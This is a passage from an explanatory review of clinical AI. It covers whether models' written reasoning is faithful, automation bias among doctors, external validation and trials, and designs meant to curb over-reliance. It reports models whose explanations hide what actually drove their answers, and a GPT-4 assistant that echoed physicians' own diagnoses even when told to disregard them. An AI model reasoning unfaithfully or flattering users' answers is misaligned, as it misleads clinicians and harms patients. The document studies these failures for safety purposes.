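Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this on their smallest model, which has 14 billion parameters. They took 40 reasoning traces that had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading statement. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the same question without the statement, and had the model continue from there 30 times. The statement was no longer in the input, so if the model still moved towards the wrong answer, the reasoning it had already written must have carried the influence.

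After an invented finding, the wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the trace, compared with about 70% of the way through after a bare assertion. So the written reasoning helped produce the answer, even though it did not reveal what had first led the model toward it.

In other models, the reasoning seems to matter less. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed clinical details in exam questions. When they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across 11 open models, the reasoning failed to mention the changed detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. Corrupting the chain of thought, or not asking for one, did not make the models less accurate.

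The 72.9% rate is less serious than it sounds. Two clinicians found that the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of the changes they reviewed, so a good model would often have given the same answer. It might also have had no reason to mention a patient's new age if age did not affect the diagnosis. The open models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their rates ranged from 26% to 96%. This part of the analysis left out the study's three commercial models because their reasoning was not available.

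A test that removes facts instead of changing them has a similar weakness. Afolabi and colleagues had each model quote the part of the question it used for each step, then blacked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer, but an unchanged answer does not show that the model had ignored the removed text. One question describes a baby with repeated infections, silver hair, pale skin and an unusual blood smear, and a doctor who used all four clues would probably still recognise the syndrome if one were missing.

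The best evidence of unfaithful reasoning therefore comes from the planted hints, because the researchers know that these hints changed the answer. This evidence shows that a model's explanation can omit something that determined its answer, but not how often this happens without planted hints.

### True statements and a wrong diagnosis

Checking whether a model's statements are true may not help a doctor much in judging its diagnosis. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, had dermatologists rate the reasoning of several open models about skin photographs. For the two best, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, the dermatologists rated the text as highly factual whether or not the diagnosis was right. For example, a model can mistake ringworm for psoriasis and still correctly write that psoriasis causes thick, scaly patches with clear edges.

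Right and wrong answers differed more in how specifically the text described the photograph. On hospital cases, MedGemma's average specificity score was at least 4.1 when the diagnosis was right and at most 1.2 when it was wrong. Vague descriptions are easy to notice, so a dermatologist could use them as a warning sign. But the study did not test whether doctors who looked for vagueness would catch more errors. A GP who asks the model because she cannot identify the rash may also be unable to tell whether a specific description is correct.

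### Why fluent reasoning might lead people to defer

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that written reasoning encourages people to treat a model as an expert. Phrases such as "first I identify" and "upon reconsidering" make the output look like the work of a mind. People defer to the model only if they also believe it knows more than they do, just as they would trust only someone with the relevant knowledge to calculate a drug dose. Lack and colleagues think that decades of comparing computers with experts have taught people to believe this about AI.

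A doctor who reads a model's explanation may stop weighing the evidence herself. In one study cited by Lack and colleagues, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't". Lack and colleagues also warn that people generalise too far from one success. If a model explains a common pneumonia well, a doctor may trust it with a rare lung disease that seldom appeared in its training data.

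They want companies and trainers to discourage people from asking models for reasons, and they would limit such reasoning in high-stakes settings. Their paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no new experiment. In one study they cite, citations raised people's trust in an answer even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. In another, fewer than 1% of people who saw an AI summary in Google's search results clicked through to a source. Both findings suggest that people are reassured by sources they do not read, but neither study is about doctors or step-by-step reasoning.

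The experiment by Spitzer and colleagues tests more closely whether step-by-step reasoning makes radiologists defer to a model. Radiologists did not follow wrong diagnoses noticeably more often with the reasoning than with the plain answer, which does not support the strongest version of the argument. The effect may depend on expertise. Lack and colleagues describe a dermatology experiment in which explanations, some written by language models, increased automation bias among members of the public, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

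Researchers could test this idea directly by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis with the same facts, once as a bare list and once as a first-person account of the model's reasoning. If doctors followed the second version more often, the style would be the cause. Developers could then keep the checkable facts and drop the imitation of thinking. This would be better than removing reasons altogether, because the emergency doctor could still see that the model had cited crackles she never heard.

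Even a faithful explanation may fail to make people reject a wrong answer, as in the apartment-price experiment. Lack and colleagues warn that the same could be true of written reasoning. A model might accurately report that it diagnosed pneumonia because of fever, cough and a white area on the X-ray, when the patient has lung cancer. The doctor may find those reasons convincing because she would have given them herself.

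### Older models and newer ones

How often these systems mislead doctors depends on their error rates, which have been changing quickly. Spitzer and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, although their radiologists took part in late 2025. Chanda and colleagues chose Llama-4 Scout because a hospital could run it on its own computers, which matters for confidential patient data. With a search system, Llama-4 Scout correctly answered about 86% of the questions from which they drew their sample. GPT-5 with the same search system correctly answered 93% of a slightly larger set that included those questions, so its error rate was about half as high.

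In the CORA study, wrong advice led physicians to give up a right answer 17 times in 736 decisions, or about 23 times per 1,000. If wrong advice were half as common and physicians responded to it the same way, the rate would be about 12 per 1,000. They might respond differently if they became complacent or if the remaining wrong advice came with better arguments.

Real patients can also be harder than test questions. Jiang and colleagues compared models on public collections of skin images and on photographs from hospital consultations. GPT-4.1 included the right diagnosis among its first three suggestions for 42% of cases in one public collection, but only 25% of the hospital cases. Adding the referring clinician's notes raised the hospital figure to 39%. The notes helped most when they already suggested a diagnosis. When they left out important facts or contained mistakes, the models were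 often wrong too.

Newer models still have this weakness. GPT-5.4, the most recent model in any of these tests, chose the wrong option about half the time when it was told, in one unsupported sentence, that this option was correct.

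## Can validation replace explanation?

Linzmayer and Elhadad found GPT-5.4's weakness by testing it on thousands of questions, not by reading its explanations. Ghassemi and colleagues want hospitals to judge all clinical AI this way. But "validation" covers several kinds of test, and a model that passes one can fail another.

### What each test measures

Developers start with internal validation. They might train a model on 8,000 of their 10,000 X-rays and then test it on the other 2,000. This shows whether the model has done more than memorise its training images. However, all 10,000 images come from the same scanners and wards, so a shortcut that worked in training will also work in the test. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), internal validation almost always overstates how well a model will do in practice.

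External validation tests a model on patients from other places or periods. It can expose shortcuts that work only at the original hospital and show whether risk scores still match how often patients have the disease.

Neither test involves a clinician, so neither can measure automation bias. A randomised trial can capture its effects by comparing patients whose clinicians use the AI with patients whose clinicians don't. If clinicians accept wrong advice or ignore good advice, the AI group's results get worse. The model's performance on its own can be a poor guide to those results, as when GPT-4 did far better alone than the doctors who could consult it.

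After release, monitoring can show whether the system still works as patients, equipment and staff habits change.

All of these tests also depend on measuring the right outcome. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an algorithm that US health systems used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. If researchers had tested only its cost predictions, it could have passed at every hospital.

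### A pneumonia detector at other hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

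The internal score was so high partly because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for disease, gave an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital's images separately, its AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

To confirm the cause, they trained more networks on sets of images in which they controlled how common pneumonia was.

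| Pneumonia in the training images | AUC on new images from the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network in the second row looked much better in internal validation, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana.

Performance was significantly worse at a new hospital in three of the study's five comparisons. The other two used the Indiana images, only 39 of which showed pneumonia, so the researchers could have missed a real drop.

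A heat map might not have revealed the problem. Zech and colleagues trained another network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Its heat maps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient. But many other parts of the image also contained clues. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia detector could therefore pick up clues about the hospital from the lungs themselves, and its heat map would still look sensible.

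External validation can also miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Doctors treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so a model might learn to look for the tube instead of the air around the lung. It could do well at any hospital yet miss untreated patients. A heat map precise enough to show the tube might be more useful here than a test at another hospital. Testing the model only on patients without tubes would also expose the fault.

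### Errors hidden by the average

A model's average accuracy can be high even when it does poorly on a small group of patients. For example, a pneumonia detector that is right for 92% of 1,000 patients could still be wrong for all 50 who have lung scars from old tuberculosis.

| | Patients | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scars | 950 | 893 | 57 | 94% |
| Scars | 50 | 27 | 23 | 54% |
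| Everyone | 1,000 | 920 | 80 | 92% |

The model is barely better than chance for patients with scars, but this doesn't show in the overall accuracy. A subgroup analysis, which calculates accuracy separately for each group, reveals the problem immediately, but a heat map for one of the 50 patients with scars might not. It might highlight the scarred part of the lung whether the model is right or wrong, and a doctor could easily accept that area as a sensible place to look for pneumonia.

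A subgroup analysis works only if someone thinks of the group, records who belongs to it and tests enough patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023. Fewer than half had a reported sample size, and the median of those reported was 300. In a sample of 300 patients, about 15 would have scars. If the model were right for eight of them, its true accuracy for such patients could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. That is clearly worse than 94%, but the hospital would not know how much worse. For a condition that affects 1% of patients, the sample would include about three people, too few to show anything useful.

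### What happened to the Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model was already widely used when Wong and others published an external validation in 2021. Abdelqader and colleagues report that the model had an AUC of 0.63 at a large academic hospital, missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Results from a single site could not show how well the model worked elsewhere. External validations have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

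This first version was a logistic regression, which is among the easiest kinds of model to interpret. Its use of antibiotics as an input may have contributed to its poor results. Doctors usually order antibiotics once they suspect an infection, so an alert that depends on them may come too late to be useful. Anyone who read the list of inputs could have raised this objection, but they could not have learned from reading the model that it would miss two-thirds of cases.

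Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret. Hospitals can adjust it using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. For the second row below, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

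| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The less readable model did better at every site. It also stayed fairly accurate, with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

At least 74% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied widely between hospitals. It was a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients with sepsis. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend that each hospital validate the model locally.

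Validation helps patients only if hospitals act on it. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, four years after its poor results, while 95 had the new one. Wong and colleagues did not test whether the new version saves lives.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

The Swedish mammography trial MASAI is much stronger evidence because it measured what happened to women whose radiologists used the AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

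Earlier results had shown that screening with AI detected more cancers with less reading. The final results, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89).

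The confidence interval for all interval cancers runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial shows that AI-supported reading was not much worse on this measure, but it does not show that it was better. The increase in sensitivity, however, was statistically significant.

These results include the effects of any automation bias, which some studies of AI in real screening cannot capture. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another trial of AI in mammography, in which the AI acted as a third reader and radiologists could not see its results when they read the images. That design can show whether AI finds extra cancers, but not whether seeing its output changes how radiologists read.

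MASAI is good evidence that patients can benefit from a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. The software marked suspicious areas on the mammograms, but radiologists could not see why it had marked them. The trial is weaker evidence for dropping explanations altogether, because the marks gave radiologists something to check quickly. All radiologists who used the AI had access to the marks, so the trial cannot show how well the system would have worked without them.

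The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* notes that the trial took place in one country, with one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Less experienced radiologists might do worse, since they were the most easily misled in the experiment with planted errors. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England launched a larger trial in November 2026, which is expected to include nearly 700,000 women over three years.

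### How many devices have been tested this way?

Few AI devices have evidence as good as this. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial, and four of those trials were retrospective. Three devices had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Only nine of the 34 trials reported a subgroup analysis.

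The true number of trials is probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could have missed trials that universities started after a device was cleared. Their definition also excludes diagnostic accuracy, which can be reasonable to test first.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting* found only six randomised trials for the 691 devices it covered. Of the 305 devices whose data collection method was described, 49 had purely prospective data, which is collected for the study rather than taken from old records. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 devices in which 24% had no clinical performance study and only 2% of the studies were randomised trials.

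For most devices, then, the validation that would replace explanations has still not happened.

### Monitoring after release

Some faults appear only after hospitals start using a device. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. More testing might have prevented some of these recalls, but companies that skip testing may also be less careful in other ways.

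Recalls depend on someone noticing a fault. Most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, according to Abdelqader and colleagues. To monitor a model properly, a hospital has to compare the model's outputs with what later happened to patients, but the model can distort that comparison.

Wong and colleagues, for example, counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics and the patient's organs were failing. If an alert leads a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose kidneys are failing for another reason, that patient may be counted as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. But if an alert leads to early antibiotics that stop an infection before it damages any organs, the alert looks like a false alarm. Wong and colleagues think the distortion in their study was probably small, because recorded sepsis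 rates did not change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

Missed cases are even harder to monitor. Karraz and Shahin (2026) suggest in *MDEF-AI*, without having tested the idea, that clinicians treat the absence of an alert as reassurance. If a radiologist then misses a nodule that the software also missed, the incident report will record a human error and may not mention the AI. A hospital could look for such misses by having a second radiologist check a random sample of scans that the software passed as normal.

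Explanations shown to individual doctors would not solve these problems, but they might help the hospital's monitoring team if the team collected them. If lactate suddenly became the main reason given for half of all sepsis alerts, the team could ask whether the laboratory had changed its equipment.

### New software and new patients

Trials take years, and the software can change before they finish. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before the trial's final results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 117,709 mammograms from the Norwegian screening programme.

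The newer version was better overall. It gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. But 11 of the 737 lost the top score. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist instead of two would have read the mammograms that lost the top score.

An explanation from an updated version would show what the software now flags as suspicious, but not what it no longer flags. Running each update on stored images is a better check and takes far less time than a trial, but it can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores. One advantage of explanations is speed, since developers can use them to look for obvious faults before any trial begins.

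Patients and equipment change too. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that detected Covid-19 on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second group from the same institution, whose scans ran for almost another year.

In principle, explanations could reveal such changes sooner than outcome data, because each explanation arrives with its prediction, while outcome data for interval cancers can take two years. But a heat map could easily fail to show a difference like the one at Mount Sinai, where the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers and the hospital stored the emergency images with inverted colours. A network could distinguish the two departments' images every time. Zech and colleagues noticed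 the difference only when they looked through the images themselves.

### Is this patient an exception?

Even an excellent trial reports results for groups, while a doctor has to decide about one person. Subgroup results help her apply the trial to that person. If she knows that the pneumonia detector is right for only 54% of patients with tuberculosis scars, which a heat map would not show, she has good reason to give its advice little weight when she sees scars on the X-ray.

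But a patient can also be an exception in ways no study recorded. For the patient whose blood sample stood too long, a list of inputs could show the doctor that the sepsis alert depended on an unreliable lactate result, which no accuracy figure could do. Explanations have their clearest advantage over validation in such cases, but only when the doctor has information about the patient that the model lacks. They may be much less useful when the input is correct but the model interprets it wrongly, as with the biased model that Jabbour and colleagues tested.

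A hospital could test whether such a list helps its own staff during validation. It would show half of its doctors the alerts with the list and the other half the alerts alone, then count how many false alerts each group acted on.

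## Other ways to reduce over-reliance

Hospitals can also change when and how doctors receive an AI's advice, without having to explain the model. Most of these measures have been tested only on written cases or stored images, and several make doctors less likely to follow right advice as well as wrong advice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A doctor who sees an AI's "pneumonia, 85%" before she has studied the X-ray may never form her own opinion. Cognitive forcing functions are measures that make people stop and think when making a decision. Medicine used some before AI, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs.

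In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three cognitive forcing functions with AI advice. They showed photographs of meals to 199 members of the public, who had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly for 75% of the meals. In the forcing conditions, people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. In the ordinary conditions, the advice and its explanation appeared immediately.

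| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals, so accuracy on the other three quarters must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. Forcing probably made people reject some good advice too. If the AI had been wrong for 5% of meals and people had responded the same way, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%.

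People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences were significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. These people also benefited most, following wrong advice 57% of the time with forcing and 77% without it. The drop among everyone else was smaller and could have been due to chance.

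Cognitive forcing does not always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on psychiatric violence risk with 373 participants, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. They relied on the AI too much less often when they got part of the explanation for its suggestion and had to work out the rest than when they got no explanation. A full explanation reduced over-reliance more, perhaps because a complete path is easier to check than a partial one.

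Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's could also make a doctor defend it. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. A doctor who has just typed "asthma" may therefore dismiss an AI that correctly suggests heart failure, and feel reassured by one that repeats her mistake.

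### AI as first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the timing of AI advice with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other group wrote their answers first, using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers. The software could also compare the two analyses and criticise each diagnosis.

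The second group scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterwards, while the group that saw the AI first scored 85%. The 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a difference much below 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

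Seeing good advice early did no harm in this trial. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, and the AI alone scored 87%, so a doctor who simply copied it would have done well. The trial therefore cannot show whether making doctors commit first would protect them better when the advice is bad.

The AI-second design also had an unexpected fault. Physicians pasted their answers into the software along with the case, and the AI tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when they were in its input, compared with 3% when they were not. Everett and colleagues report that the physician's answer sometimes influenced the AI even when they had told it to disregard that answer. A doctor who thinks she is getting a second opinion may therefore be reading a better-argued version of her own.

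Software could keep the AI's and the doctor's opinions independent by getting the AI's analysis before the doctor gives her answer, then hiding it until she has committed to one. She might still be too attached to her own opinion.

### Warning lights

General scepticism also makes doctors miss right answers, so a warning that appears mainly when the advice is wrong would be more useful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases.

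Half of the design was a general reminder. Physicians in the treatment group saw how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical tests. They also saw an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice, based on the average rating from three language models. According to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva record of the trial, the light worked as follows:

- red if the average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
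- orange if it was above that but below 100%
- green if it was 100%

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the few randomised results in which a simple addition to the screen improved doctors' answers when much of the advice was wrong. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from the effect of the general reminder, and the confidence interval includes very small benefits.

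A green light beside wrong advice could do more harm than no light. Suppose an AI gives wrong advice for 100 patients, and doctors accept it for 50 of them when there are no lights. With lights, they accept 20% of the wrong advice marked red and 90% of the wrong advice marked green. If 80 of the 100 errors get a red light, doctors accept 34 errors (16 + 18). If only 40 get a red light, doctors accept 62 (8 + 54), more than they would without lights. At least 58 of the errors must get a red light for doctors to accept fewer than 50. This doesn't count the harm from doctors rejecting right advice because of a false red light.

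The trial did not test this directly. Its registered design has no deliberately wrong signals, so a planted error would get a green light only if all three models missed it. The researchers planned to compare results by colour, but the preprint's abstract reports only the overall difference in scores.

The models may also catch planted errors more easily than real ones. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which also gave the advice being rated. If it gives a wrong diagnosis because it misunderstands something, it may rate that diagnosis highly for the same reason, and the other models may share the misunderstanding. An error that a researcher inserts by hand doesn't come from the model's misunderstanding.

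### Reminding doctors who is responsible

Doctors might check AI advice more carefully if they know they will be blamed for a mistake. Liu and Wu tested this with 96 physicians in China in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). For each of ten written cases, the physicians gave an initial diagnosis, saw advice and reasons from GPT-5.2, and could revise their diagnosis if the advice differed from it.

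| What physicians were told about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| Responsibility is shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Sharing responsibility seemed to make them less accurate, though this could be due to chance. Reminders at points of disagreement raised accuracy by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Physicians who got these reminders were also the best at judging how likely they were to be right.

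The timing may explain the result, since a doctor can easily forget a general statement by the seventh case. But Liu and Wu do not report accuracy separately for right and wrong advice. The reminders may have helped physicians accept good advice more than reject bad advice. Physicians who received reminders changed their diagnoses more often than the control group did, which is consistent with this explanation.

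The reminders also missed errors that the physician and the AI shared, because the software moved on to the next case whenever the two agreed. Such errors are common, since Cusacovich and colleagues found that doctors often reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without seeing its answer. Liu and Wu acknowledge that doctors on a busy ward might also start to dismiss the reminders without reading them. Nobody in the experiment faced a real complaint or lawsuit, so it provides little evidence of how doctors respond to actual liability.

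### Training

Courses in AI literacy, which teach doctors how to write good prompts and judge the answers, may not prevent over-reliance. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors still misled physicians who had this training. About 70% of these physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

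Like that trial, the traffic-light trial had no untrained group, because all its physicians had at least 10 hours of training. But it shows that trained physicians still had room to improve.

Training may be better at helping doctors benefit from good advice than at helping them recognise bad advice. Cusacovich and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that language models help physicians more when combined with AI-literacy training or a collaborative workflow. But a doctor can learn to get better answers from a model without learning to recognise the bad ones.

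A course's content may matter more than its length. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 members of the UK public an AI's assessments of skin lesions, each with a heat map and a reliability score. Beforehand, some participants saw examples of reliable or unreliable predictions. Others also learned that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the AI's answer. Only this warning reliably helped people match their trust in each prediction to the AI's performance. Practice did not help, at least over 15 cases.

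The study measured trust ratings, not whether people rejected wrong advice, and its participants were not clinicians. Still, it suggests that courses should cover a model's specific weaknesses, such as the pneumonia detector's errors in patients with tuberculosis scars, rather than only warn that AI makes mistakes.

### Letting the AI decide the cases it is sure about

All these measures are meant to help doctors use the AI's advice better. Another approach is to divide the cases, so that the AI decides some and doctors decide the rest without seeing its answers, which leaves them no advice to over-rely on.

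In *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues (2023) estimated how this would work for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a dangerous lung condition that doctors often miss. They used separate readings by physicians and an AI of 414 chest X-rays from 115 patients. The AI passed an X-ray to a physician if it estimated the probability of ARDS to be between about 36% and 64%.

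| Who decides | Accuracy | X-rays a physician reads |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | 80.8% | 100% |
| Physician, using the AI's answer when unsure | 82.4% | 100% |
| AI alone | 84.7% | 0% |
| AI, passing on X-rays when unsure | 86.9% | 20.8% |
| Weighted average of physician and AI | 87.1% | 100% |

Deferral worked because the AI and the physicians struggled with different X-rays. On the X-rays where the AI was unsure, it was right 59.6% of the time and physicians were right 69.8% of the time. Using the physicians' answers for these X-rays, which made up 20.8% of the total, adds about 2 percentage points of accuracy (20.8% × 10.2), nearly the whole gain over the AI alone.

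The reverse arrangement worked less well because physicians expressed high uncertainty about only 5.6% of the X-rays. They therefore rarely turned to the AI, even though they were wrong about 19% of all the X-rays. A hospital that simply makes an AI available for difficult cases may have the same problem.

The drawback of deferral is that no doctor looks at the X-rays the AI is sure about. Based on the published figures, the AI would have been wrong on about 9% of these (roughly 28 of 328), compared with about 16% for physicians reading the same X-rays.

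These are calculations from stored readings, not results from a hospital that worked this way. The accuracy differences are small for a study of this size. The correct answers came from the combined judgement of other physicians, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. Deferral also fails when the AI has high confidence in a wrong answer. A model that has learned to recognise a hospital's scanner, like the one Zech and colleagues studied, could have high confidence in all its answers and never defer.

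### Does a human check on every case still help?

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored at least as well as doctors using it, though the difference was not statistically significant. Its lead was much larger in the earlier GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviewed. These results raise the possibility that a doctor's check makes the final answer worse.

Whether it does depends on two numbers:

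net gain from the check = AI mistakes she corrects − right AI answers she overturns

Suppose a doctor corrects 30% of the AI's mistakes and replaces 5% of its right answers with wrong ones. Over 100 cases, the results would be:

| AI's right answers | Mistakes corrected | Right answers overturned | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 90 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| 98 | 0.6 | 4.9 | −4.3 |

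The doctor is equally careful in each row, but her check becomes harmful as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes for her to catch and more correct answers for her to wrongly overturn. To keep helping, she would have to overturn the AI less often and be better at choosing when to do it.

However, this calculation treats all mistakes as equal. A check that prevents three missed heart attacks is worth having even if it also leads to five unnecessary blood tests. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that the best single model in one benchmark made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases. Newer models may make fewer, and the figure does not show how many of these errors a doctor would catch. A hospital deciding whether to drop the check needs that number more than an average score.

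The AI's high scores also came from cases in which someone had already taken the history, examined the patient and written down the relevant findings. Everett and colleagues note that their trial assumed this work had been done and did not assess it. In practice, a doctor might hear about a new medicine that is missing from the record, or notice that the patient looks much sicker than his blood results suggest. An AI that scores 87% on the written case might do much worse without a doctor to gather this information.

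The argument for removing the human check is stronger for a narrow task such as reading an X-ray, where the AI receives the image directly. Farzaneh and colleagues also considered having one physician read every X-ray and a second physician decide whenever the first disagreed with the AI. They estimated that this would be only slightly more accurate than deferral (87.1% versus 86.9%) but would require about six times as many physician readings.

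Nobody has shown that this holds in routine care. The Swedish mammography trial kept at least one radiologist on every examination, so its good results do not show that hospitals could do without one. A hospital that tried deferral could have physicians re-read a random sample of the X-rays the AI had decided alone. Re-reading one in ten would raise the physicians' share of the work from 21% to about 29% and give the hospital a chance to notice if the AI had started making confident mistakes.

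## What the law and regulators require

As of December 2026, neither EU law nor US federal law has a general rule requiring clinical AI to explain each output. Several texts come close, but they are easy to misread because they mix three different demands.

If a system reports "pneumonia, 85%" for a feverish 70-year-old, a requirement to explain the output means showing why it gave 85% for him. A requirement to describe the model means telling the hospital which patients the developers used, how they tested it and where it fails. A requirement for human override means that the doctor can reject the advice and treat him for heart failure. A developer can meet the requirement for a description by thoroughly documenting a black box, without explaining any of its outputs. A heat map on an untested model would meet the requirement for an explanation but not the one for a description.

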